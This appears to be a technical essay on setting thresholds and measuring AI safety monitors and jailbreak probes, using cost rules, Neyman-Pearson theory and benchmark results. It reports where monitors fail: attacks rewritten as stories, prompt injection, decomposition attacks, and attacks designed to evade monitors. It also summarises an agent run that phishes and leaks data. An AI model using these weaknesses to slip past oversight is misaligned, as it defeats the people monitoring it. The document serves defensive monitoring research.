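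Earlier in the project, misses had a weight of only 1. The paper reports the same probe design under both weightings:

| Error on test data | Misses weighted 5 | Misses weighted 1 |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms, ordinary short prompts | 0.7% | 0.21% |
| False alarms, ordinary long prompts | 1.23% | 0.37% |
| False alarms, short benign security questions | 6.71% | 2.01% |
| False alarms, benign multi-turn security conversations | 11.48% | 1.64% |
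| Misses, short attacks | 8.58% | 16.71% |
| Misses, long attacks | 3.03% | 9.96% |
| Misses, multi-turn attacks | 26.25% | 39.38% |
| Misses, known jailbreaks | 2.41% | 7.67% |
| Misses, attacks rewritten as stories | 42.46% | 69.61% |

With the lower weight of 1, false alarms on ordinary prompts fell by about 70%, but the probe missed roughly twice as many short attacks and 70% of the attacks that another model had rewritten as stories. The team judged these miss rates extremely high and raised the weight to 5. The change in threshold may not account for the whole difference, because the team also used the weighted error to pick the best of 100 training runs for each design. The overall test error was lower with a weight of 1 (0.88% compared with 2.64%), but only because that average counts misses less, so it can't be used to judge which weighting is better.

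The team also tried hard cut-offs on the false-positive rate but dropped them because the discontinuities made the results too confusing. With a 1% cut-off, a probe with a rate of 0.99% passes and one with a rate of 1.01% fails, even if the second catches many more attacks. A weighted sum changes smoothly, which helps when comparing many similar probes, although a weighted sum and a cut-off can lead to the same threshold.

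Weights of 50 and 5 look as though a false alarm matters ten times as much as a miss. The weights apply to error rates, however, and real traffic contains far more benign cases than harmful ones. The cost ratio they imply is

cost of a miss ÷ cost of a false alarm = (weight on misses ÷ weight on false alarms) × (1 − prevalence) ÷ prevalence.

If 1 case in 10,000 is harmful, the final weights make a miss count as much as about 1,000 false alarms (one tenth of 9,999). The dollar example has the same ratio, so the weights give its monitor the same threshold of 2.17. With a weight of 1 on misses, a miss would count as much as about 200 false alarms, and the monitor would flag about 250 trajectories a day with a recall of 0.38. If 1 prompt in 100 were an attack, the final weights would make a miss count as much as only about ten false alarms. Anyone who sets such weights should therefore work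 out how many false alarms a miss equals at a realistic prevalence.

### From a cheap probe to a language model

Kramár and colleagues also combined the probe with a language model in a cascade with two thresholds. The system treats a prompt as benign if the probe's score is below the lower threshold and as an attack if the score is above the upper one. The language model reads and classifies only the prompts that score in between. Running the probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as running the language model. A cascade with Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower weighted error than Flash alone, at about one fiftieth of the cost.

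To find the best pair of thresholds, the team starts by having the language model judge every prompt. The team then returns prompts to the probe from the two ends of the score range, each time choosing the end where saving a call adds less error. This follows the same logic as the shadow price, with language-model calls as the scarce resource. A team with a fixed budget for calls may need to alternate randomly between two pairs of thresholds, but this is never necessary to reach the lowest error.

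At the lowest-error setting, the probe passed about 8% of prompts to the language model according to one part of the paper and about 3% according to another. Passing on more than that made the results worse, because the probe was sometimes right where the language model was wrong. The confidence intervals overlap for most settings, so the evidence for large savings is stronger than the evidence for better accuracy.

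In the example, acting without an audit on cases above the upper threshold would save reviewers almost no work, because a trajectory scores above 4.93, the point where harm is as likely as not, only about once every nine days. Nearly all the savings come from the lower threshold, which determines how many benign cases reviewers can skip.

### Pricing a catastrophic miss

One objection to the expected-cost rule is that nobody can put a number on the loss from a catastrophe. The figures for ordinary losses are often missing too. For the monitor experiments, Gao chose a false-alarm limit instead of the cost formula and did not measure the losses from false reviews or blocked tasks in any particular application.

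Avoiding the question does not remove the price, though. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, answer a similar objection in medicine. If a model gives a patient a 40% risk of cancer and nobody can tell whether that is high or low, the model is no use for deciding on a biopsy. Once a doctor does settle on a cut-off, it implies how bad a missed cancer is compared with an unnecessary biopsy. A monitor's threshold likewise implies that a catch is worth C ÷ p, where p is the probability of harm at the threshold. With audits at $100, different values for a catch would lead to these thresholds in the example:

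| Value of a catch | Threshold | Flags worth auditing per day | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 3.10 | 101 | 0.28 |
| $36,400 | 2.58 | 505 | 0.47 |
| $100,000 | 2.17 | 1,500 | 0.63 |
| $1 million | 1.25 | 10,600 | 0.89 |
| $10 million | 0.33 | 37,100 | 0.99 |

The second row shows the price implied by the current budget. An organisation that could buy more audits at $100 each but stays at 500 is acting as if catching a harmful trajectory were worth about $36,400. Its managers may not know the right figure, but they can probably tell whether $36,400 is absurdly low. The implied price also depends on the assumed prevalence. If only 1 trajectory in 100,000 were harmful, the same threshold would imply a price of about $364,000.

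With staffing fixed, the exact price of a miss hardly matters to the person setting the threshold. Any value above $36,400 justifies more than 500 audits, so the threshold stays at 2.58 whether a catch is worth $100,000 or $10 million. A higher value does strengthen the case for hiring. At $1 million per catch, the shadow price is about $2,640 instead of $174, and the organisation would want around 530 reviewers instead of 75. The people who decide the size of the team therefore have the most need to discuss the price of a miss.

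When the price is uncertain, the rule uses its average rather than its most likely value. If 1 harmful trajectory in 1,000 causes a loss of $1 billion, those losses alone add $1 million to the average loss from a harmful trajectory, ten times the $100,000 in the example. Rare catastrophes can therefore account for most of the average, and estimates of how often they happen are usually poor. This is a more serious problem than the lack of a known price, because writing down the implied price does not reduce the uncertainty.

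A monitoring team may find it easier to say how many trajectories it would open to find a harmful one than to estimate costs in dollars. Vickers and colleagues imagine a doctor who would do no more than ten biopsies to find one high-grade prostate cancer. That limit implies a risk threshold of 10%, and it means the doctor considers missing such a cancer nine times as bad as doing an unnecessary biopsy. Similarly, a team willing to open up to 1,000 trajectories to find a harmful one would set its threshold at 0.001, as in the example.

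### Net benefit

The answer to that question is also enough to measure how useful a monitor is. Vickers and Elkin introduced a measure called net benefit in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). It counts the harmful cases caught and subtracts the false alarms at an agreed exchange rate:

net benefit = prevalence × recall − (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate × w,

where w is the odds at the threshold probability. For a threshold of 0.001, w is 1 ÷ 999, so 999 false alarms cancel out one catch. With unlimited reviewers, the example's monitor would catch 6.3 harmful trajectories a day and raise about 1,500 false alarms, for a net benefit of 4.8 per 100,000 trajectories. That makes it as good as a monitor that catches 4.8 a day without a single false alarm. Auditing nothing has a net benefit of 0, and auditing everything has one of about −90.

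A decision curve plots a monitor's net benefit over a range of threshold probabilities, alongside the net benefit of acting on every case and of acting on none. If one monitor has the highest curve throughout the range that people consider reasonable, they can choose it without agreeing on an exact threshold probability.

Limited capacity reduces what a monitor can achieve. Singh, Shah and Vickers (2023), in *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, call the benefit that remains the realised net benefit. In one of their examples, a model guides admissions to an intensive care unit with only three free beds. They also consider a softer limit, where the hospital can convert surgical beds for patients at very high risk, but false positives in those beds carry a higher penalty. This recovers some of the lost benefit.

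In the example, the limit of 500 audits lowers the net benefit from 4.8 to 4.2. Suppose the organisation could borrow reviewers from another team at $200 per audit. It should give them only trajectories with at least a 0.2% chance of being harmful, which adds about 220 audits a day. These audits would prevent about $50,000 of losses and cost about $43,000. The gain of about $7,000 is small, and it would shrink if the borrowed reviewers cost slightly more.

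### Comparing monitors when the costs are uncertain

The organisation may have to choose a monitor before it knows the costs or the size of the review team. Drummond and Holte (2006) describe expected cost under a range of cost assumptions as the preferred measure in research on cost-sensitive learning. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, argue that most machine learning papers still use measures that don't fit the decisions people make with the models. They had a language model analyse 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. More than half of the relevant papers at two of the conferences reported accuracy, the share of cases a model classifies correctly. Accuracy treats a miss and a false alarm as equally costly, and in the example a monitor that never flags anything has an accuracy of 99.99%.

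Flores and colleagues choose a measure based on whether a fixed budget ties the decisions together and whether the threshold is known in advance. If reviewers will audit exactly 500 trajectories a day, ranking monitors by precision or recall among the top 500 gives the same order as ranking them by net benefit, so the comparison doesn't require error costs. If the decisions are independent and the costs are known, net benefit is the right measure. For independent decisions with uncertain costs, which they consider the most common situation, they recommend averaging over the plausible range of costs.

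Flores and colleagues average a model's regret, the extra cost of its decisions compared with perfect ones. The Brier score, the mean squared difference between predicted probabilities and what happened, equals the average regret over every cost ratio from 0 to 1. Most of those ratios are irrelevant to a given decision, so Flores and colleagues limit the average to an interval from a to b. They raise any prediction below a to a, lower any above b to b, and calculate the squared error. They then subtract the error that perfect predictions would have after the same adjustment and divide by b − a.

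Scoring models only over the range of plausible thresholds can change which one looks best. For example, doctors disagree about whether to start recommending the drug tamoxifen at a breast cancer risk of 1.66%, 2% or 3%. Flores and colleagues compared four models, including one trained specifically for decisions around 2%. That model had the worst ordinary Brier score, at 0.0415 against 0.0263 for the others. When the score covered only thresholds between 1.66% and 3%, it had the best, at 0.000545 against 0.000662.

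The averaging method matters for AI safety monitors because the plausible costs span a wide range. If a catch may be worth anything from $10,000 to $1 million, the threshold probability lies between 0.01 and 0.0001. Averaging evenly over these probabilities puts 91% of the weight above 0.001, where a catch is worth less than $100,000. Flores and colleagues offer a second version, based on the logarithm of the predicted probabilities. It averages evenly over the log-odds, which puts about half of the weight on each side of 0.001, and it suits an organisation that is unsure of the order of magnitude of its costs. Both versions require scores on a probability scale, so a monitor's ratings of trajectories from 1 to 10 would first have to be converted to probabilities at the prevalence of real traffic.

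## Setting the threshold by the Neyman-Pearson rule

The Neyman-Pearson rule is to maximize recall while keeping the false-positive rate at or below a ceiling, α (alpha), which is about 0.5% in the example. Using the rule doesn't require a numerical estimate of how bad a miss is.

In *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, Neyman and Pearson (1933) doubted that probability theory could show whether any single scientific hypothesis is true, so they looked for rules of behaviour that would seldom lead people wrong in the long run. For a monitor, the hypothesis to test is that a trajectory is benign. Rejecting it means flagging the trajectory, and a wrong rejection is a false alarm.

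A team can always make false alarms rarer by flagging fewer trajectories, but choosing which ones to flag is difficult. In the example, flagging the highest-scoring trajectories gives a recall of 47% at a false-positive rate of 0.5%. Flagging a random 0.5% of trajectories would give the same false-positive rate but a recall of only 0.5%.

### The lemma and its proof

Neyman and Pearson proved that the best rule sets a threshold on the likelihood ratio. If a rule flags every case with a ratio above some number k and no case with a ratio below it, then no rule with the same or a lower false-positive rate has higher recall. The likelihood-ratio test is thus a most powerful test at its significance level, in the terms of the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Neyman-Pearson lemma*. Power here is recall, and the significance level is α.

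The proof compares the likelihood-ratio rule with any other rule whose false-positive rate is no higher. Cases that both rules flag don't affect the comparison. Let A be the cases that only the likelihood-ratio rule flags, and B the cases that only the other rule flags. Let h(A) be the share of all harmful cases that fall in A, and b(A) the share of all benign cases that fall in A. h(B) and b(B) are defined the same way for B.

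1. Every case in A has a ratio of at least k, so h(A) ≥ k × b(A).
2. The rival has no more false alarms, so b(A) ≥ b(B).
3. Every case in B has a ratio of at most k, so k × b(B) ≥ h(B).

Together these give h(A) ≥ h(B). If the team switched to the rival, it would lose the harmful cases in A and gain only those in B, so its recall could not rise.

The allowed false-positive rate works like a fixed budget. A case's likelihood ratio is the recall gained per unit of false-positive rate when the monitor flags it. Flagging the cases with the highest ratios first, until the budget is used up, gives the most recall.

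### What the lemma assumes

The lemma doesn't account for how serious each error is. Neyman and Pearson reasoned that if an error is unavoidable, it doesn't matter on which sample it happens. That is reasonable for false alarms if each one wastes an audit of the same length, but less reasonable for misses when some agents can do far more damage than others.

The Neyman-Pearson rule also assumes that the two score distributions are known. In practice a team estimates them, so a threshold that meets α on test cases may exceed it on real traffic. In simulations in Tong, Feng and Li's *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016), this kind of threshold exceeded α about half the time.

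The third assumption is that there is one fixed kind of harmful case. Sometimes this matters less than it seems. Neyman and Pearson work through a test of whether a bell curve's mean is higher than expected, and find that the same rule is best however much higher it is. The same holds for the example's monitor. If harmful trajectories had a mean score of 1.5 or 3.5 instead of 2.5, a threshold of 2.58 would still give the highest recall of any rule using the scores at an α of 0.5%. That recall would be 0.14 in the first case and 0.82 in the second.

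The result does not hold if harm can shift scores in either direction. Suppose one kind of sabotage produces unusually high scores, and another produces unusually low ones because the agent does almost nothing that the monitor can read. The best rule flags the top of the range for the first kind and the bottom for the second, so no single rule is best for both. Neyman and Pearson concluded that such problems need some further principle. A team that knew how common each kind was could combine them into one harmful distribution and apply the lemma to that, but this fails if an adversary chooses the mix.

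### When a higher score is weaker evidence

A threshold on the raw score is optimal only if higher scores always come with higher likelihood ratios. This condition can fail if, for example, a monitor rates trajectories from 1 to 4 and gives its top score mainly to authorised security tests, which look alarming but are harmless.

| Score | Share of benign trajectories | Share of harmful trajectories | Likelihood ratio |
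|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.4% | 4% | 10 |
| 3 | 0.5% | 40% | 80 |
| 2 | 4.1% | 30% | 7.3 |
| 1 | 95% | 26% | 0.27 |

With α at 0.5%, a threshold on the raw score can flag only the trajectories that score 4, because also flagging the 3s would raise the false-positive rate to 0.9%. Recall is then 4%. Flagging only the 3s uses the full 0.5% and has a recall of 40%.

Few teams would be comfortable ignoring their monitor's highest scores. They could instead give the monitor a list of authorised tests, so that these no longer take up so many of the highest scores. Either way, they first have to notice the problem, which the ROC curve can reveal. Ashby and Wenger (2023), in *Statistical Decision Theory*, prove that for a smooth curve the likelihood ratio always rises with the score if and only if the curve keeps getting flatter from left to right. The curve for the monitor in the table gets steeper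 at first, with its slope jumping from 10 to 80 at a false-positive rate of 0.4%.

Ashby and Wenger report that curves from experiments on human perception nearly always have the expected shape. We can't assume the same for a language model that assigns suspicion ratings. However, a small bump in a curve drawn from few harmful cases may be due to chance.

The effect of misordered scores also depends on where the misordering occurs. If harmful scores in the running example were twice as spread out as benign ones, very low scores would also be evidence of harm. At an α of 0.5%, the optimal rule would flag scores above 2.58 or below about −4.25. Flagging the low scores would add only 0.04 percentage points of recall, so a single threshold would lose almost no recall. The security tests do much more damage because they use up the false-positive allowance in the range of scores the team reviews.

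A correct ordering makes the best use of the score, but the score may leave out information in the trajectory, and no choice of threshold can recover it. Neyman and Pearson give an example with five measurements whose true average is known. The task is to detect whether their spread is twice what it should be, with a false-positive rate of 1%. The best test uses distances from the known average and misses 42% of such cases. A test that uses distances from the sample's own average misses 49%, because it ignores the known one.

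### Ties at the threshold

Neyman and Pearson assumed continuous measurements, for which exact ties essentially never happen. Monitors that rate cases from 1 to 10 produce them constantly.

Suppose such a monitor gives a 10 to 0.1% of benign trajectories and 15% of harmful ones, a 9 to 0.2% and 15%, and an 8 to 0.8% and 24%. The likelihood ratios are 150, 75 and 30, so the scores are in the right order. Flagging everything from 9 upwards leaves part of a 0.5% allowance unused, while flagging everything from 8 upwards more than doubles it. The exact solution is to flag all the 9s and 10s and a random selection of the 8s. The share of 8s to flag is

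(α − false-positive rate above the tie) ÷ share of benign cases in the tie,

which here is (0.5% − 0.3%) ÷ 0.8%, or a quarter.

| Trajectories flagged | False-positive rate | Recall | Flags per day | Harmful cases caught per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 and 10 | 0.3% | 30% | 303 | 3.0 |
| 9, 10 and a random quarter of the 8s | 0.5% | 36% | 504 | 3.6 |
| 8, 9 and 10 | 1.1% | 54% | 1,105 | 5.4 |

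The proof still works with this change. The tied cases have a ratio of exactly k, so they satisfy both the first and third steps, whichever of them the rule flags. Random selection is therefore as good as any other selection based only on the score. It is also safer than taking the first 8s to arrive each morning, which would leave every 8 from the afternoon unread.

A tie-breaker that carries information about harm is better still. Averaging five ratings per message, as Pramod and colleagues did for most of their models, allows 46 different scores instead of 10. If the finer scores help separate harmful cases from benign ones, a team can use the remaining 200 audits on the more suspicious of the messages scored 8.

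The expected-cost rule never needs to randomise. All cases scored 8 have the same probability of being harmful, so either all of them are worth auditing or none are, except at the exact break-even point, where the choice makes no difference. Randomising is useful only when a limit allows the team to audit some, but not all, of a group of equally suspicious cases.

### The cost ratio behind each ceiling

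The running example has no ties, and the likelihood ratio rises with the score. The Neyman-Pearson rule at an α of 0.5% therefore sets the threshold at 2.58, the score that 99.5% of benign trajectories fall below. The harmful scores determine what share of harmful trajectories this threshold catches, but they don't affect where it is set.

The expected-cost rule gives the same threshold if a catch is worth about $36,400, or 364 audits. A short derivation explains why the two rules can always agree in this way. Tanner (1961), in *Physiological Implications of Psychophysical Data*, credits it to Fox, one of the founders of signal detection theory. Suppose a team wants to maximise

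recall − W × false-positive rate,

where W is the amount of recall it would give up to avoid one unit of false-positive rate. Flagging a particular kind of case adds its probability among harmful cases and subtracts W times its probability among benign cases. The total is highest when the team flags every kind of case for which this difference is positive, and those are the cases with a likelihood ratio above W.

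The Neyman-Pearson rule starts from α and finds the W that produces it. W is then the Lagrange multiplier on the false-positive limit, the same device that gave the shadow price of an audit. Under the expected-cost rule, the average net gain per trajectory is

prevalence × recall × (B − C) − (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate × C,

where B is the value of a catch and C the cost of an audit. Dividing this by prevalence × (B − C) doesn't change which threshold is best, and it leaves recall − W × false-positive rate, where W is the likelihood-ratio threshold that the expected-cost rule gave earlier.

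The expected-cost rule thus starts from the costs and the prevalence, calculates W, and accepts whatever false-positive rate results. As α or the cost ratio varies, both rules move through the same thresholds. In the example, each ceiling corresponds to one value for a catch, measured in audits:

| α | Threshold | W | Value of a catch, in audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 100 | 101 |
| 0.5% | 2.58 | 28 | 364 |
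| 1% | 2.33 | 15 | 679 |
| 5% | 1.64 | 2.7 | 3,730 |
| 10% | 1.28 | 1.1 | 9,240 |

W shows how much recall a slightly looser ceiling would add. Raising α from 0.5% to 0.51% adds ten false alarms a day and about 0.28 percentage points of recall. With ten harmful trajectories a day, the team would catch one more roughly every 36 days, after about 360 extra audits. If the team thinks one more catch isn't worth that many audits, α is too high. If the catch seems easily worth them, α is too low or the team needs more reviewers.

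### When prevalence or the monitor changes

The two rules give different thresholds once conditions change, because one holds the false-positive rate constant and the other holds the cost ratio constant. Suppose both initially give a threshold of 2.58. Then either harmful trajectories become ten times as common, rising to 100 a day, or the monitor improves so that harmful trajectories have a mean score of 3.5.

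| Situation | α fixed at 0.5% | A catch worth 364 audits |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Threshold 2.58, 505 flags, 4.7 of 10 caught | Threshold 2.58, 505 flags, 4.7 of 10 caught |
| Ten times the prevalence | Threshold 2.58, 546 flags, 47 of 100 caught | Threshold 1.65, 4,980 flags, 80 of 100 caught |
| Better monitor | Threshold 2.58, 508 flags, 8.2 of 10 caught | Threshold 2.70, 358 flags, 7.9 of 10 caught |

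When prevalence rises, the Neyman-Pearson threshold does not change, but the expected-cost rule lowers its threshold because each flag is now more likely to be correct. The lower threshold adds about 4,430 audits a day and catches 33 more harmful trajectories, an average of 134 audits per extra catch. This is clearly worthwhile when each catch is valued at 364 audits.

An organisation with 500 audits a day can't run as many as the cost rule calls for. Even keeping α at 0.5% would put it slightly over budget because of the extra correct flags, so it would have to raise its threshold to about 2.61. The expected-cost calculation is still useful because it shows a change that the false-positive rate doesn't. The last of the 500 audits would now prevent losses worth more than ten times its cost, whereas at the starting point those losses were about equal to its cost.

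A threshold that doesn't depend on prevalence is useful when the prevalence is unknown. In *Intentional Control of Type I Error over Unconscious Data Distortion*, Xia, Zhao and colleagues (2018) studied posts on the Chinese platform Sina Weibo, where censors had removed an unknown share of the posts about real strikes. They prove that if deletion is random within each class, the best Neyman-Pearson classifier is the same before and after censorship. The classifier that minimises total errors, however, tends to miss more strike posts as censors delete more of them. Five standard methods missed between 67% and 100% of the strike posts, while versions with a 20% limit on these errors missed between 15% and 20%.

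Monitoring teams have a similar problem, since they rarely know how much harm their monitor misses. But the theorem holds only if the remaining harmful cases look like the ones that disappeared. If harmful trajectories become more common because agents start doing something new, the monitor may score them differently, and in that case the recall figure would no longer apply.

When the monitor improves, the Neyman-Pearson rule uses the whole improvement to raise recall. The expected-cost rule uses most of it to raise recall but also cuts 150 flags a day. Auditing those 150 flags would catch one more harmful trajectory every three days. That is about 450 audits per catch, which is more than a catch is worth under the assumed costs. A team with spare reviewer time may still want to do these audits.

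*Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) describes the same choice in breast cancer diagnosis. General radiologists reading mammograms without a statistical aid caught 67% of cancers at a false-positive rate of 20%. With the aid, they could catch 80% at the same false-positive rate, or still catch 67% at a false-positive rate of 8%. Among 1,000 patients at a referral hospital where 32% have cancer, they could use the aid to find 42 more cancers or to raise 82 fewer false alarms. The Neyman-Pearson rule with a fixed false-positive limit always leads to the first option.

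### How detection theorists chose between the rules

Signal detection theory grew out of military engineering. Ashby and Wenger trace terms such as "miss" and "false alarm" to the Second World War, when radar and sonar operators had to decide whether a faint signal was an enemy submarine. In the early 1950s, Peterson, Birdsall and Fox worked out the mathematics of an ideal detector at the University of Michigan. Tanner applied it to human perception. Green and Swets extended it into a general theory of how people detect and distinguish stimuli (Acoustics Today, 2021).

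Peterson, Birdsall and Fox derived the expected-cost rule for this setting in 1954, as the condition on the slope of the ROC curve described earlier. It became the field's general rule, and Green and Swets set it out in their 1966 textbook. The rule suited laboratory work because experimenters chose how often the signal appeared and the payoff for each kind of answer. They could change the payoffs and watch people become more or less willing to report a signal. Few monitoring teams know their prevalence or costs as well as those experimenters did.

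Swets, Dawes and Monahan call expected value the most general goal and list the Neyman-Pearson goal among simpler ones. They consider a fixed false-positive rate suitable when people can say that some rate, such as 10%, is acceptable and anything higher is intolerable. A review team that cannot get more hours is close to this situation, although exceeding its limit by one flag does little harm. Kaivanto and Steel (2019), who apply the theory to how much evidence scientists should demand, go further and argue that nobody can set a threshold properly without considering base rates. A team can calculate a Neyman-Pearson threshold without knowing the prevalence, but it needs at least a rough estimate to judge whether its α makes sense.

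These researchers mostly dealt with much more common signals. Swets and colleagues put the slopes at thresholds people use in practice between about 1/5 and 5. The slope at the example's threshold is 28, because harm is rare and audits are few. The same condition applies, but a monitoring team works on a much steeper part of the ROC curve, where experience from clinics is a poor guide to a reasonable threshold.

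The theory of choosing thresholds spread faster than its use in practice. In *The Science of Choosing the Right Decision Threshold in High-Stakes Diagnostics*, Swets (1992) presented decision analysis as a way to fit a threshold to the situation and its purpose. Eight years later, Swets and colleagues still described calculating the best threshold as "little known or used".

### The choice in machine learning

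*Imbalanced classification* (Feng, Zhou and Tong, 2020) compares three approaches to data in which one class is rare. One is to minimise the total number of errors, which means flagging only cases that are more likely than not to be harmful. In the running example, this puts the threshold at 4.93, which hardly any trajectory reaches. The other two are the expected-cost rule (called cost-sensitive learning in machine learning) and the Neyman-Pearson rule.

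They object to cost-sensitive learning mainly because the costs are often unknown and can be difficult or even immoral to assign. One workaround they mention is to weight errors on the rare class in proportion to its rarity. In the example, a miss would then count as much as 9,999 false alarms, so the threshold would fall to 1.25 and the monitor would flag about 10,600 trajectories a day, 21 times what the reviewers can audit. The workaround also implies that a single miss becomes less serious as harm becomes more common, which is hard to defend. A limit based on review capacity at least comes from something the organisation can measure.

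Feng and colleagues limit the more serious error, which in disease diagnosis is telling a sick patient that they are healthy. The monitoring rule limits the less serious error, false alarms, because they use up the reviewers' limited time. A team could reverse this by allowing at most 20% of harmful trajectories to go unflagged and then minimising false alarms. In the example, the threshold would fall to about 1.66 and the monitor would produce around 4,860 flags a day, so the team would need nearly ten times as many reviewers.

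## Reporting recall at a fixed false-positive rate

Researchers who test monitors often report recall at a false-positive rate of 1%, 5% or 10%. To get the 1% figure, they find the threshold that 1% of the benign test cases exceed and calculate the share of harmful cases above it. The result is one point on the measured ROC curve. The Neyman-Pearson rule also starts from a limit on false alarms, but it is a method for choosing which cases to flag, while recall at a fixed rate only describes how one score performed on one test.

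A reported recall may therefore be lower than the monitor's scores allow. The monitor described earlier that gave its top score mainly to authorised security tests would have a reported recall of 4% at a false-positive rate of 0.5%, although flagging a different score would give a recall of 40%.

A false-positive rate set on one dataset may not hold on another. *Telling FIBS* (2026) describes probes that detect sabotage and deception, with thresholds set at the 95th percentile of the scores of 2,500 honest examples, which should give a false-positive rate of 5%. On a test of whether models lied about relying on an answer key, one probe design had false-positive rates between 0% and 7% on most of the larger models, but on two small models, that design and another flagged between 20% and 97% of the honest answers.

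### Two monitors with the same AUROC

Even so, recall at a fixed false-positive rate is more useful than AUROC to a team with few reviewers. The review team in the example can handle false-positive rates up to 0.5%, and AUROC gives that range only 0.5% of its weight. *Beyond Easy Wins* (2025), a benchmark for detectors of AI-written text, proposes a version of AUROC that halves the weight with every five-percentage-point increase in the false-positive rate, but this still puts only about 7% of the weight on that range.

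Suppose an organisation is choosing between two monitors. Benign scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on both. Monitor A gives harmful trajectories similar, moderately high scores, with a mean of 1.98 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Monitor B gives them a mean of 3.95 and a standard deviation of 2, so it scores many of them very high and overlooks a few. Both have an AUROC of 0.96, the same as the example's monitor. These are points on their ROC curves:

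| False-positive rate | Recall, monitor A | Recall, monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.67 |
| 0.5% | 0.12 | 0.75 |
| 1% | 0.24 | 0.79 |
| 5% | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| 10% | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.98 |

With 500 audits a day, monitor A would catch about one of the ten harmful trajectories, and monitor B would catch seven or eight. The curves cross just below a 10% false-positive rate, so a paper that reported recall only at 10% would rank monitor A slightly higher.

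Real classifiers show the same kind of reversal. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi et al., 2025) tested whether language models classify unsafe text better if they reason before answering. Reasoning generally improved accuracy, but at a false-positive rate of 1%, a fine-tuned safety classifier caught 40.0% of unsafe text without reasoning and 13.8% with it. The reasoning version had looked much better at its default threshold, where it caught 76.9%, but its false-positive rate there was 15.3%.

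The researchers traced the problem to overconfidence. In one case, the model initially gave a harmless text a 9% probability of being unsafe, then raised it to 99% by the end of its reasoning. Mistakes like this are among the highest scores, so raising the threshold enough to remove them would also remove correct flags. Combining the scores from both modes recovered most of the advantages of each.

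The same problem arose earlier in research on privacy attacks used to determine whether a person's data was in a model's training set. According to Chegini and colleagues, privacy researchers showed in 2022 that such an attack could score well on average measures yet identify nobody at a realistic threshold, and they recommended reporting recall at false-positive rates below 0.1%. An attack that gives a certain answer for one person in a thousand and a random guess for everyone else is a serious breach, but its AUROC is barely above 0.5.

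A 2025 proposal would extend this practice to monitors for misaligned AI. Researchers would report recall at false-positive rates of 0.1%, 1% and 5%, and draw the ROC curve with logarithmic axes. The range from 0.1% to 1% takes up a quarter of the plot's width on a logarithmic axis that runs from 0.01% to 100%, compared with less than a hundredth on an ordinary axis.

### The misuse monitoring benchmark

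The benchmark by Pramod and colleagues shows how AUROC and recall compare across many monitors. It contains 6,219 traces, or records of agent runs, and covers decomposition attacks, which split up harmful requests, and prompt injection attacks, which use hidden instructions.

The dataset has the 582 harmful and 583 benign decomposition traces mentioned earlier, plus 582 harder versions of the harmful ones with unrelated benign requests mixed in. The injection part has 1,881 traces in which the agent obeys the hidden instruction and 947 in which it refuses. The other 1,644 traces copy the start of a decomposition attack but end with the agent refusing to continue.

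The team tested 17 monitor configurations. Fourteen were prompts for a general language model, and three used guard models, which are classifiers trained to label text as safe or unsafe. For each configuration, they chose the most sensitive threshold that flagged at most 10% of benign traces. The table shows five of the prompts, all run on Google's Gemma 4 26B. "In time" is the share of harmful traces first flagged during the attack.

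| What the monitor judges | Decomposition: AUROC | Recall at 10% | In time | Injection: AUROC | Recall at 10% | In time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message alone | 0.904 | 0.784 | 0.334 | 0.921 | 0.815 | 0.624 |
| The intent behind the whole conversation | 0.960 | 0.956 | 0.166 | 0.521 | none | none |
| The agent's latest action, in context | 0.952 | 0.943 | 0.433 | 0.985 | 0.997 | 0.949 |
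| Suspicious quotes picked out by a first model call | 0.953 | 0.932 | 0.495 | 0.990 | 0.995 | 0.900 |
| User messages and tool outputs only | 0.945 | 0.944 | 0.136 | 0.511 | none | none |

"None" means that no threshold kept the false-positive rate within 10%. The monitors that judge content fail on injection because the benign traces also contain the hidden instruction, so the monitors find it whether or not the agent obeys. Asking the same model to judge the agent's latest action instead raised the AUROC from 0.521 to 0.985.

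AUROC was a poor guide to recall even at this loose limit. On decomposition attacks, three of the Gemma prompts had AUROCs between 0.904 and 0.911. One caught 78% of harmful traces and another caught 94%. The third, which included eight worked examples, could not get below a false-positive rate of 15%.

The guard models did fairly well on decomposition but not on injection. Llama Guard 4, given the benchmark's own list of forbidden behaviour, had a recall of 0.895 on the main decomposition set and 0.520 on injection. Its categories describe harmful content, and none covers an agent following an instruction its user never gave.

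These recall figures come from thresholds chosen on the same benign traces used to measure the false-positive rate. The researchers also tried setting the thresholds beforehand on a separate tenth of the benign traces, which was only 58 traces for decomposition. The actual false-positive rates of the monitors they report then ranged from 1.3% to 13%. Average recall barely changed, but the monitor with the 1.3% rate caught 54% of harmful decomposition traces, compared with 86% at its original threshold.

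The benign traces also have to resemble real traffic. When the agent refused a decomposition attack before doing anything harmful, the monitors that judge actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these traces on most models, several times the intended 10%. If 1% of the example's trajectories were refusals of this kind and the monitor flagged 40% of them, those flags would use up 400 of the 500 daily audits.

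Gemma wrote everything in the benchmark's traces except the original requests and the openings of the injection runs, and it invented the new tool outputs. The high recall figures are also little evidence of how well a monitor would catch an agent that hides its own sabotage. Pramod and colleagues point to SLEIGHT-Bench, a set of 40 attacks designed to evade monitors. At a false-positive rate of 1%, half of the attacks evaded a monitor based on Claude Opus 4.6 in all ten attempts.

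### When the flag comes too early

The "in time" columns count a harmful trace only if the monitor first flags it between the agent's first commitment to a harmful action and the tool call that completes the attack. In the 72-message run mentioned earlier, the agent commits to sending a phishing email at message 25 and emails the stolen data to the attacker at message 68, so a first flag between those messages is in time. The median length of this window is 10 messages for decomposition and 2 for injection.

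The monitor that judges the intent of the whole conversation caught 95.6% of decomposition attacks, but only 16.6% on time. Nearly all the difference comes from flags that were too early. The monitor often flagged the user's request, one message before the agent acted on it. Counting only flags on the agent's own messages would raise the on-time figure to 41%.

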